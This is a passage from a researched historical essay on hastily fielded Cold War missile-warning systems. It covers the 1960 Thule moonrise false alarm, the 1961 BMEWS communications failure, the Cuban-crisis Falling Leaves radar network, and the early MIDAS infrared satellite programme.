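# Missile-warning systems fielded in haste: arms-race pressure, testing and false alarms

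## How missile warning works and why states hurry to field it

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers, communications and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. The United States began building such systems against ballistic missiles in the late 1950s, the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and China more recently. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes the task as detecting an attack before the missiles arrive, early enough for leaders to establish its size and origin, estimate the damage and choose a response.

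Governments have often put missile-warning systems on duty before engineers had finished or fully tested them, because they feared a rival's missiles more than faults in their own sensors. False alarms have followed on both sides. It is not clear that haste was to blame, since some of the worst alarms came from programmes that had run late, from operators' procedures, or from natural events that designers had not expected.

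### From launch to decision

A land-based missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in a little under half an hour. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what must happen on the American side in that time. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the booster, which burns for four to seven minutes, and immediately transmits the data to warning crews at several command centres. The main ones are NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches over North American airspace, and US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, the crews must report whether their confidence that a nuclear attack is under way is none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a telephone or video conference.

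Around the tenth minute, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers use the tracks to update the predicted impact points. The president has until roughly minute 17 to choose a response. If the president orders a launch at that point, the order goes out to the crews by about minute 20, and their missiles leave the silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

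Estimates of the president's share of this time vary. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works on nuclear risk, gives two or three at best. These estimates probably differ because the sources count different amounts of the briefing as deciding. The time the missiles need to launch also limits how late the president can decide. According to a 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles, the American silo-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, so if the order came much later than minute 20, incoming warheads could destroy them in their silos or just above them.

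Submarine-launched missiles leave far less time to respond. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, put the longest possible notice at several hours for a bomber attack and several minutes for a submarine missile attack. A procedure in which the president faces a choice at minute 17 is too slow for a submarine attack. Warning crews also have more trouble identifying whose missile it is, because it is launched from the open ocean.

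Much of the crews' work is ruling out signals that pose no threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the launch point and direction whether the missile threatens anyone the command has to protect. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

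American practice also calls for dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an attack. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite but produces no matching radar echo, and an aurora can disturb a radar but has no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect. Radar also measures trajectories more accurately than the satellites do, which gives a better idea of the scale of an attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, state that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensors have detected the threat. This seems to conflict with Blair's timetable, in which the radars report after officers have already called the president. Most likely, satellite data alone can start a conference, but confirming an attack requires radar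 too. If so, dual phenomenology gives less protection against false alarms in the first ten minutes than it does at the final judgement.

### Two ways of being wrong

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, either by failing to report it or by reporting it too late. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave the example of operators who may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft and start a war. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, tightening the criteria against one error loosens them against the other.

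Turner, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, used hypothetical numbers to show how steeply false warnings may rise when a system is set to catch more attacks. In the example, an attack consists of 20 missiles launched within five minutes, the system detects each launch with probability 0.7, and natural events cause 20.6 false detections an hour. A computer counts the detections of the past five minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches a threshold. With the threshold at 11, the system catches the attack about 95% of the time and issues two false warnings a year. Lowering the threshold to 8 lets it catch the attack 99.87% of the time, but Turner's formula gives about 280 false warnings a year.

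The rate of false warnings is just as sensitive to the natural background. With the threshold back at 11, ten false detections an hour produce one false warning in roughly six centuries. Twenty an hour produce three every two years, and fifty produce about 3,000 a year. A designer who underestimates the background by a factor of two or three may therefore deliver a useless system, and engineers learn the background level by running the sensors for a long time.

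The right threshold depends on what people will do with the warning. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, Hayes reports, American commanders have chosen speed and accepted more false reports. A soldier who runs to a shelter unnecessarily loses little. Strategic warning has to meet a much stricter standard, but the rate of false reports, though adjustable, can never reach zero, according to the 2011 instruction.

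### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no actual system. Suppose that a system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as test launches and reflections of sunlight, and misreads 1 in 10,000 of them as an attack. That makes 0.1 false alarms a year, or one a decade. Suppose also that a real attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and that the system detects it 99% of the time, which makes 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

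0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The sensor in this example is excellent. The low figure comes from the rarity of attacks, and it changes as soon as that assumption changes: in a crisis so grave that the yearly chance of attack stood at 1 in 10, the same alarm from the same sensor would be about as likely true as false. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, list the international situation among the things that American assessors weigh when they judge a warning. They are right to weigh it, but the practice gives most protection in quiet times and least in a crisis, when a false alarm is easiest to believe.

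A second sensor, independent of the first, that wrongly agrees with a false alarm once in 1,000 cases would reduce confirmed false alarms to 0.0001 a year. Assuming for simplicity that it also confirms every real attack the first one detects, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 1% to about 91%. This improvement is the reason for dual phenomenology, and no plausible improvement to a single sensor would do as much.

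The benefit of confirming an alarm with a second sensor depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several checks meant to be independent, as when both sensors' reports pass through the same defective computer. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from such a fault, a confirmed alarm is real about 47% of the time instead of 91%. If one in ten does, the figure falls to 9%, and if all of them do, it falls to 1%, the same as with a single sensor. In 1980, for example, a faulty computer chip caused American warning displays to show a Soviet attack.

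Turner had already calculated how requiring agreement between systems reduces false warnings. Under his assumptions, three independent systems with two false warnings a year each would together give six a year if commanders acted on any one, one in 31 years if they waited for two to agree, and one in 24,000 years if they waited for all three. When reports are spread over five minutes, waiting for all three takes on average about 2.4 minutes longer than acting on the first. The larger difficulty is that false detections by different systems may not be statistically independent. Turner's calculations for a single system indicate how much this can matter. The 20.6 false detections an hour that led to two false warnings a year would lead to 149 if the same number arrived in pairs, because one natural event triggered two sensors and the computer failed to recognise a single cause. If they arrived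 in threes, there would be more than 1,000 false warnings a year.

Shared equipment creates the same weakness on a larger scale. Hayes points out that the same American satellites and ground stations serve both battlefield and strategic warning, so one misconfiguration could affect both. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises the related concern that China's interest in merging data from different kinds of sensors could undermine the practice of checking one against another.

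### On duty before it is finished

Initial operational capability is the date on which a military declares a system usable, often before the system is complete. Some radar sites or part of the software may still be missing. Acceptance into service is the military's formal decision to take over a system and rely on it. The Soviet Union left a clear gap between construction and acceptance. According to Podvig, builders completed the first two early-warning radars, in Latvia and on the Kola Peninsula, in 1968–1969, and the military accepted the system in August 1970. A larger network then went on combat duty in two parts, in October 1976 and January 1979.

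Concurrency means building or operating a system while still developing and testing it. This can save years if the design is sound, but otherwise crews discover the faults on duty, and engineers have to repair equipment that no one is willing to switch off.

A respectable argument for concurrency in missile warning is that the decisive test is never available. Turner observed that warning of an attack in progress allows only limited trials, mostly against the missile tests of one's own and other countries, and that analysts must infer the rest. An official under pressure can fairly tell the testers that another year would not show whether the system could handle a mass attack. This argument is weaker for false alarms, because a system running on live data will produce them on its own. Shadow operation, in which a new system runs on live data while commanders still rely on the old one, reveals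 some of these faults, though one that appears once a decade will usually stay hidden through a one-year trial.

### The reasons for hurry

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many American politicians and officials came to believe in a missile gap, a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. By the time intelligence had dispelled the idea in 1961, the first American warning radars were already on duty. Those who believed in the gap overestimated Soviet missile numbers, but they had reason to fear an attack because American bombers stood on a limited number of known bases and needed some minutes to take off. Without warning, a fairly small salvo of missiles might destroy most of them on the ground.

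Missiles in silos brought a different problem because they can neither move nor hide. Chambers and colleagues note that bombers can relocate if warning comes soon enough and that submarines on patrol are very hard to find. The owner of a silo missile who detects incoming warheads cannot move it to safety but can launch it before they arrive.

Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. American officials usually prefer the term "launch under attack", which some writers reserve for launches on firmer evidence. The idea is as old as the sensors. In mid-1959 Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, remarked that once sensors could detect a Soviet attack in its launch phase, they might give the United States time to fire its missiles before losing them. A Strategic Air Command history of 1968 suggested that firing on warning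 was the best military answer to submarine missiles aimed at the silos, so the weapon that left the least time to think also strengthened the case for deciding quickly. China's early-warning counterstrike posture, as the Jamestown Foundation describes it, is similar.

A government that wants the option of launch on warning needs working sensors first, and it is pressed to field them quickly because every month without them counts as a month of exposure. It also needs better sensors than any other use of warning requires. Podvig points out that the short time available pushes assessment and decision towards near-automatic procedures, which leave little or no chance to recognise an error.

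Rivals also push each other to field warning systems sooner. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how a modest initial chance of attack might grow as each side fears that the other will strike out of fear. A government that believes its rival is nervous enough to strike first wants a warning system sooner, and the rival may see the new radars as preparation for war.

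Political deadlines and contractors' interests are harder to document, since few people write down that an election or an anniversary fixed a date. A minister who has promised a system by a certain year faces criticism as soon as the deadline is missed, whereas a false alarm may come years later, when someone else holds the post. A contractor paid on delivery has an incentive to deliver, and may well win the contract for repairs. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article on attack warning, recommends strict adherence to acquisition regulations, among other fixes, which suggests that American programmes have strayed from them.

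Fielding a system in haste can still make sense. A country with no warning may invite the attack it fears, and it will try to protect itself in other ways, some of them dangerous. One is to keep bombers permanently in the air, which Turner said good warning would make less necessary. Nuclear-armed American bombers on such flights crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. An imperfect system also deters almost as well as a perfect one. Turner doubted that raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% would add anything to deterrence, since no sane attacker would accept odds of 19 to 1 against. He left open whether 80% might be enough.

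That argument covers missed attacks but not false alarms, so its strength depends on how forces respond to a warning. Turner expected a low-level warning to alert the forces, a stronger one to send bombers into the air, and only the highest to trigger a launch. An unfinished system that errs once or twice a year may be good enough for bombers, which can turn round, but it is nowhere near good enough for missiles, which nobody can recall. Chambers and colleagues answer that American crews have correctly identified every false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* recounts that Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged the idea technically viable in 1969 but opposed it because he feared what a small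 attack, an accident or a false alarm would set off.

In practice, governments use the same warning system for the bombers and the missiles. The National Security Archive traces the first rudimentary American ability to launch on warning to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The United States built this chain of radars after Sputnik, and it gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice.

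## 1957–1961: The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System and the moonrise alarm

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) began in June 1955, when US air defence planners asked for three northern radar sites to detect and track Soviet intercontinental missiles, which would take the shortest route to North America, over the Arctic. The US Air Force thought it could not afford the estimated $1.3 billion and shelved the plan. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, the Air Force quickly reversed that decision because of Sputnik. On 7 November 1957, within five weeks of the launch, it issued a new requirement that revived parts of the old one, and in January 1958 Congress appropriated money for the first site.

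American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the first construction schedule matched that forecast. Thule, on the north-west coast of Greenland, was to be ready in 1959, Clear in Alaska in early 1960 and a British site in 1961. That left about two years to develop, ship and erect radars with antennas 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, on permafrost, far inside the Arctic Circle. The forecast, like the supposed missile gap, proved badly wrong, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles by the end of 1960.

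Funding limits soon delayed the project. In May 1958 the Secretary of Defense capped spending on Thule, Clear and a display centre in Colorado at $822.7 million. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that by October the target for Thule had moved from 1959 to September 1960. Funding remained uncertain, and the Air Force decided to aim for a limited capability to stay close to the new date. The project therefore lost about a year without gaining any testing, and from then on the Air Force kept to its date by leaving out equipment.

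The plan that the Air Force approved in November 1958 left out equipment that mattered for false alarms. The design had called for two kinds of radar at each site. A scanning radar had a fixed antenna that swept two thin, fan-shaped beams across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A tracking radar had a movable dish that could follow a single object. According to Ray, the tracker was meant to reduce the rate of false alarms and to supply the data for predicting where missiles would land. Under the approved plan, Thule and Clear would open with only scanners, and the British site, at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, would have only trackers. The scanners also lost a third beam that had been in the original design.

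Ray's dates and costs for the three sites are as follows.

| Site | First planned date | Initial operational capability | Fully operational | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule | 1959 | 1 October 1960 | 30 January 1961 (automatic operation) | $425 million |
| Clear | Early 1960 | 30 September 1961 | 31 December 1961 | $350 million |
| Fylingdales | 1961 | September 1963 | January 1964 | $120 million |

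The later sites were delayed, Clear by labour disputes and a serious fire in a transmitter building, and Fylingdales by 53 strikes and bad weather. However, Clear's lower priority allowed more time for testing. Its equipment was running by March 1961, and contractors tested it until September, before the site went on duty. At Thule, the builders finished in August 1960 and the site went on duty on 1 October.

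### Thule in October 1960

Thule did have some testing before that date. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) reported in August that the radars were already transmitting over the Arctic as part of an "exhaustive test program". According to FAS's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)*, a prototype radar in Trinidad had been collecting data on missiles, satellites and meteors since February 1959.

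But much work remained after 1 October, including final calibration and another round of checks. Inspectors declared the site manually operable only on 31 December, and automatically operable a month later. The Air Force had approved a single tracking radar for Thule in August 1960, but builders did not finish it until July 1961, and its tests ran to that December. The projectors for the new display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado Springs had problems through the autumn. Thule's second communications route did not fully open until September 1961. Ray also writes that construction sometimes went ahead while engineers were still developing the equipment, a practice known as concurrency.

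About 700 employees of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the main contractor, ran and maintained the site. The Air Defense Command did not formally take it over until January 1962, fifteen months after American commanders began receiving missile warnings from it.

### The moon in the beam

On 5 October 1960, four days after Thule entered service, the moon rose into the lower fan of one of its scanning radars. The echoes sent the display at NORAD to alarm level five, the highest at the time. About twenty minutes later the moon reached the upper fan, and the radar registered a second penetration. According to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. Wainstein and colleagues add that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, did the same.

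The error came from the way a pulsed radar measures distance. FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* explains that the radar times each echo, multiplies the delay by the speed of light, and halves the result because the pulse travels out and back. The method works only if the echo returns before the next pulse leaves. If the echo arrives later, a simple radar times it from a more recent pulse and calculates a distance that is much too short.

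The only available figure for Thule's pulse rate, 27 a second, comes from ArmsNet, an online equipment database of uncertain reliability. At that rate one pulse follows another after 1/27 of a second, or 0.0370 seconds, and the greatest distance the radar can measure correctly is

300,000 km/s × 0.0370 s / 2 ≈ 5,550 km

This is almost exactly 3,000 nautical miles, the range Electronics World gave for the radar in 1960, so the pulse rate is probably right.

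The moon is about 386,000 km away, and an echo from it takes about 2.575 seconds to return. During that time the radar sends 69 more pulses, the last of them 2.556 seconds after the first. The echo arrives just under 0.02 seconds after this last pulse, and the radar would place the object at

300,000 km/s × 0.0196 s / 2 ≈ 2,900 km

That is roughly the distance from Thule to Murmansk, in northern Russia. The exact figure changes with the moon's distance, but it would always fall between zero and 5,550 km, where the designers expected to find missiles.

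The moon is large enough to produce a strong radar echo despite its distance. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the moon's distance returns about 270 million times less energy than it would at 3,000 km. But the moon presents a disc of more than nine million square kilometres and reflects about 7% of the radar energy that strikes it. On a rough estimate, its echo at Thule would still have been a thousand times stronger than that of a missile with a reflecting area of one square metre at 3,000 km.

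The computer predicted no impact points because the moon did not move like a missile. To predict where a missile will land, the computer needs its speed and direction, and a missile climbing out of Russia should cross the lower fan and then the upper one. At 2,000 km the fans are about 120 km apart, and a missile rising at two or three kilometres a second would cover that in a minute or less. The moon took twenty minutes by Ray's account, and even that looks too short, since the moon climbs less than 3.5 degrees an hour at Thule's latitude. The moon was also approaching far too slowly, because the Earth's rotation carries Thule towards the rising moon at about 100 metres a second, whereas an intercontinental missile can reach 7 kilometres a second. McManus (1996), a former radar technician at Thule, confirms in the memoir *BMEWS* that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes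 did not fit a real attack.

### Conflicting accounts of the alarm

Later versions of the story are much more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar's signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, but warns that accounts of what happened next conflict. Accounts differ even more over the number of missiles. Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), published in the Washington Star eighteen months after the incident, mentions a false signal of a single missile. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens, Commonplace Facts (2025) gives nearly a thousand, and McManus gives thousands of threat warnings.

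The declassified histories by Ray and by Wainstein and colleagues give neither a number of missiles nor a percentage, but both report that the computer predicted no impact points. A review in Time supports them. It describes a television re-creation of the incident, broadcast while Kennedy was president, in which more than a hundred unknown objects appeared but the computers showed no launch point or impact points. These sources may not be fully independent, because both histories probably drew on the same command records and the broadcasters may have relied on help from NORAD, which had an interest in appearing calm. Still, the later versions give no good reason to doubt the absence of impact points, which also follows from the physics.

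The reports of a top-level alarm and a missing impact prediction are compatible. Ray lists predicted impact areas, a summary of the threat over five minutes and the alarm level among the separate outputs on NORAD's display. If the alarm level depended mainly on how many echoes arrived in a short time, the moon could have pushed it to the maximum without giving the computer a usable trajectory. The 99.9% figure may be a later interpretation of level five. Even if it was a real output, it could only have meant that random noise would rarely produce so many echoes. Such a calculation would not account for the moon, a single large reflector that returns an echo every time the beam passes. Turner found the same weakness in calculations that treat false detections as independent. The repeated echoes may also explain why the numbers vary so much, since the moon could be counted as one object, a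 hundred echoes or thousands of computer messages.

Descriptions of the military response deserve even more caution. *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of the RCA engineer Brainerd Holmes, describes bombers poised on runways across the continent. A book excerpt reproduced by Det danske Fredsakademi describes aircraft taking off and crews fuelling missiles, but it calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which was the name of a communications network in Alaska. McManus recalls that guards locked the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for several hours, but in 1960 the underground centre did not yet exist and NORAD still worked at Ent Air Force Base. Fryklund's version, in which SAC responded quickly but stopped well short of war, fits the official histories better.

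It is also unclear who first doubted the alarm. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD. In its account, Slemon asked the intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, learned that he was in New York, and reasoned that the Soviet Union would not attack a country while its leader was there. Khrushchev was indeed visiting the United Nations, but neither official history mentions the exchange. Commonplace Facts names another officer, Colonel Robert Gould, as acting commander at the time. According to Time's profile, Holmes was at home in New Jersey, listening to a description of the signals by telephone, when he realised that the radar had detected the moon.

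These stories are compatible because NORAD could reject the alarm without knowing its cause. The infrared satellites planned to complement the radars were still in development, so officers had no second type of sensor to check and had to rely on gaps in the radar data and perhaps on Khrushchev's whereabouts. The system's newness probably helped too, since officers who had used it for less than a week had little reason to trust it over everything else they knew.

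### Repairs and further false alarms

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. McManus describes the device they used, which technicians called the Moon Gater. Technicians switched it on whenever a forecast showed the moon about to rise in one of the radar's sectors, and it changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. The transmitter presumably changed frequency in step. A missile's echo would then almost always arrive while the receiver was still on the right frequency, because it took at most 0.04 seconds to return, whereas the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds and would arrive after the receiver had changed frequency. The device left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control room routinely turned yellow when it was running.

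Some later false alarms came from electrical interference near the antennas, caused by passing vehicles and the signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. The interference produced reports in only one of the two fans, so NORAD's staff did not take them very seriously. The Air Force fitted suppressors to vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they passed through both fans, at Clear as well as Thule. In July 1961 engineers installed a modification at both sites to exclude them.

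The satellite problem allows a rough comparison of the two schedules. Thule, the hurried site, had been on duty for nine months when the repair arrived, and the fault had caused false alarms during that time. Clear, on the slower schedule, was still in contractor tests two months before its operational date, so engineers corrected the fault there before anyone had to rely on the radar.

A slower schedule would very probably have exposed the moon problem too, if engineers had run the entire system from the radar to the display. The moon passes through its full range of positions in about 27 days, so a month of shadow operation should have brought it through Thule's fans several times. Extra months of testing individual parts might not have been enough. The moon must have crossed the beams during the tests of August and September, yet it caused no recorded alarm, perhaps because the transmitters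 were running at low power or the computers were not yet connected. The prototype in Trinidad had not prompted a correction either. The US Army had bounced radar pulses off the moon in 1946, so the physics was already known, but according to Wright, nobody had considered the problem during the design. Under the 1957 requirement, the system had to reject meteors and atmospheric disturbances, and a radar could meet that requirement and still report the moon.

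The missing tracker resulted more clearly from how the Air Force managed the programme. A dish that could follow the source of the echoes would have shown within minutes that the source was hardly moving. The Air Force had postponed the trackers because it didn't have the money to buy them and still meet its deadline. A later deadline would have allowed it to wait for the tracker, though it would still have needed the money.

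Some of the gaps could have caused the system to miss an attack, and these lasted much longer. The 1957 requirement included protection against jamming, but the Air Defense Command did not order ten specific improvements until after tests in the summer of 1961, at an estimated cost of more than $40 million. The Air Force installed three cheap ones, officially named "Hasty" fixes, by May 1962 and expected to complete the rest in 1966. Missiles on low trajectories could also pass beneath the radars' coverage, and according to a 1964 NORAD history, the command still wanted improvements before it would regard BMEWS as a high-confidence system. There was less pressure to correct the weakness to jamming because, unlike the moonrise problem that engineers dealt with quickly, it caused no alarms.

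### The communications failure of November 1961

Planners had taken more care over the links from the radars to Colorado. Each site was to have two separate routes, so that one could carry the warning if the other failed. Thule's first route used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then a chain of microwave relays through the eastern and southern United States. The second bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and then to Labrador, and commercial lines carried them from there. Clear had two routes by the end of August 1961, and Thule's second route opened fully on 15 September.

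Ten weeks later all contact failed at once. Fryklund's article, which first reported the failure in April 1962, describes what happened at SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. At five in the morning, lights on a signal board showed that something had gone wrong with the two radar stations. The officers knew that an enemy might begin an attack by destroying the stations. They tried to call Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

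General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered all the bombers on alert to start their engines and move to the runways. An international crisis over Berlin was under way, but intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack. Communications returned after just over four minutes, and the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed. Power let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bomber force was waiting to take off. None took off, and Fryklund notes that even if they had, they would have turned back unless they received a second order to attack.

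The supposedly independent lines all ran through one point. Disaster-Wise (2014) dates the failure to 24 November 1961 and attributes it to a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes it to an AT&T switch. The Pentagon refused to disclose the exact cause in 1962, and these later explanations are hard to check, but they agree with Fryklund that the routes met at a single place. The diagram showed separate routes across Canada and the Atlantic seaboard but not this shared point, which made a common-cause failure possible.

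Accounts also differ on how SAC learned that there had been no attack. According to Fryklund, it found out when the lines came back. Disaster-Wise mentions short-wave radio. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says a bomber's crew spoke directly to one of the radar sites, but it wrongly counts three working sites instead of two. More than one of these accounts may be right. SAC came to keep a bomber near Thule to check, if communications failed, whether the base had survived, and the bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was on that duty.

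An earlier decision had made SAC more vulnerable. In 1960 SAC had wanted to receive missile data directly from the radar sites, but Air Force headquarters refused and routed the data through NORAD. After that, any failure around Colorado Springs could cut SAC off from both radars and from the only people who could tell it what the radars were showing. Wainstein and colleagues later observed that commanders could treat interference with BMEWS, or an attack on it, as a sign of a wider attack. That made it harder for an enemy to achieve surprise by disabling the radars, but it also meant that commanders could mistake a broken telephone line for the start of a war.

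A slower schedule would probably not have prevented this failure. The shared relay caused no trouble while it worked, so another year of normal operation would have exposed the problem only if the relay had broken. To find it earlier, someone would have had to trace every leased circuit to its end, or switch off the relay stations one at a time and see which circuits failed. Haste may have made such a check less likely, but the check would have taken only days. By the time Fryklund's article appeared, engineers had rerouted the lines so that they no longer met at any point.

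## 1960–1970: An improvised radar network and a satellite held back

In October 1962, when reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba, the two operating American missile-warning radar sites, in Greenland and Alaska, both faced north. The Air Force had no system that could report a launch from the south. Within days it began assembling one from radars built for other purposes. In the same period the Defense Department refused to speed up MIDAS, the Missile Defense Alarm System, a planned set of infrared satellites whose worldwide coverage would have included Cuba.

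### Falling Leaves

American planners had considered an attack from Cuba, but only by aircraft. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes a January 1961 plan to protect Miami and other Florida cities from nuisance raids. At the time, commanders saw no likelihood of a major strike from the island. Early in 1962 NORAD asked for a system to detect missiles launched from the sea, but it did not recommend a design until March 1963.

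*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) gives the fullest account of the emergency network, code-named Falling Leaves. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, read the network's log books and unit histories to test a general theory of accidents. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long extracts. The network had three sites. A radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, that normally tracked satellites began watching Cuba on 24 October. Another space-tracking radar, at Laredo, Texas, joined on the night of 28 October, after the Air Force had sent it a display from a station in Alaska.

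The radar at Thomasville, Alabama, normally tracked aircraft. According to McMullen and colleagues, engineers from the Sperry Corporation modified it between 27 and 29 October, using equipment taken from two other stations that had recently tested it. A missile-warning crew took over before dawn on 30 October. A permanently open telephone line connected the crew to the display centre in Colorado Springs that served the northern radars.

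None of the three sites could see a missile leave its launcher, because the curve of the Earth hides distant objects near the ground. At a distance *d*, a radar sees only what is above the height

h = R × (1 / cos(d/R) − 1)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. Moorestown is about 2,070 km from the missile sites in western Cuba, which gives a height of about 350 km. For Laredo, at 1,740 km, it is about 245 km, and for Thomasville, at 1,120 km, about 100 km. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly and lowers these figures a little. The site with the best view was therefore the one whose radar was designed for aircraft. The geometry also helps to explain why crews expected no more than five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States.

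The crews also lacked parts, manuals and training. The display from Alaska arrived at Laredo without maintenance instructions, and inadequately trained contractors ran the control centre there throughout the crisis. They had no quick and accurate way to test the system. Thomasville was out of action for more than 16% of the emergency. In the site's first days on duty, the crew could speak to Colorado Springs immediately, but a classified message between the site and Air Defense Command headquarters took over two hours.

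### Three false reports in five days

The Pentagon had foreseen that missile tests might alarm the other side. Debris from an American rocket had fallen on Cuba in November 1960, reportedly killing a cow. Officials now postponed any launch that would cross the island, including one due on 24 October. Other tests from Florida continued, but nobody arranged to tell the American radar crews about them.

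On the afternoon of 26 October, a Titan II intercontinental missile took off from Florida towards the South Atlantic and appeared without notice on the screens at Moorestown. Air Force officers and civilian contractors took a few tense minutes to establish that it was heading south-east and would not land in the United States. An attack from Cuba might have given them only those few minutes of warning.

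In the extracts Kelly reproduces, Sagan finds some encouragement in the incident. The crew recognised the missile as friendly without help from a second radar, and a colonel promptly flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches. No later test of an American intercontinental missile appears to have caused an alarm.

On 28 October, operators at Moorestown told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida, and a check of the data seemed to confirm it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* names Tampa as the predicted target. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba, to check the software and displays, just as a real satellite rose above the horizon. The coincidence probably made the error harder to spot, because an operator who checked the live radar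 would have found a real object there.

NORAD realised that the report was false when the expected explosion did not happen. Laredo began operating only that night and Thomasville two days later, so there was no second radar to check Moorestown's report against. The Air Force had planned overlapping coverage for this purpose but put the first site on duty without waiting for the others.

Sagan's third case came from the Laredo site, which had just begun operating. Its crew mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia and reported them by telephone. NORAD's staff thought the call came from Moorestown, a more capable site, and gave it more weight than it deserved. In a comment on Kelly's article, a former radar operator at Thomasville recalls a launch report there that was also false and was quickly recognised as such, but gives no date.

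Official summaries left out most of this, including the network's false alarms, of which there were at least three in its first five days. The report written after the operation mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same network in any future crisis. McMullen and colleagues record that the work at Thomasville finished on schedule, but not that the radar kept breaking down. According to the American Historical Association, NORAD's historians gave the whole Cuban crisis six of the 88 pages in their summary for the second half of 1962. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) notes that the false warnings remained virtually unknown for many years.

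### How MIDAS was meant to work

Joseph Knopow, an Air Force analyst who joined the aircraft company Lockheed in 1955, had proposed a different kind of sensor from NORAD's radars: a satellite that would detect missiles by the heat of their exhaust. Waldron explains in the official history *MIDAS* that Strategic Air Command wanted a few more minutes of warning than the fifteen the radars gave, but needed independent confirmation of an attack even more. In November 1958 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which then managed military satellites, made this work a separate project, MIDAS.

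A rocket plume shines brightly in the infrared, but water vapour in the lower atmosphere absorbs much of the radiation. A satellite can detect the plume once the missile has climbed above the moist air, as Time's *Midas Satellite* explained in 1960. The vapour also dims the sunlight that the ground and low clouds reflect at the same wavelengths, so the plume stands out against a darker background.

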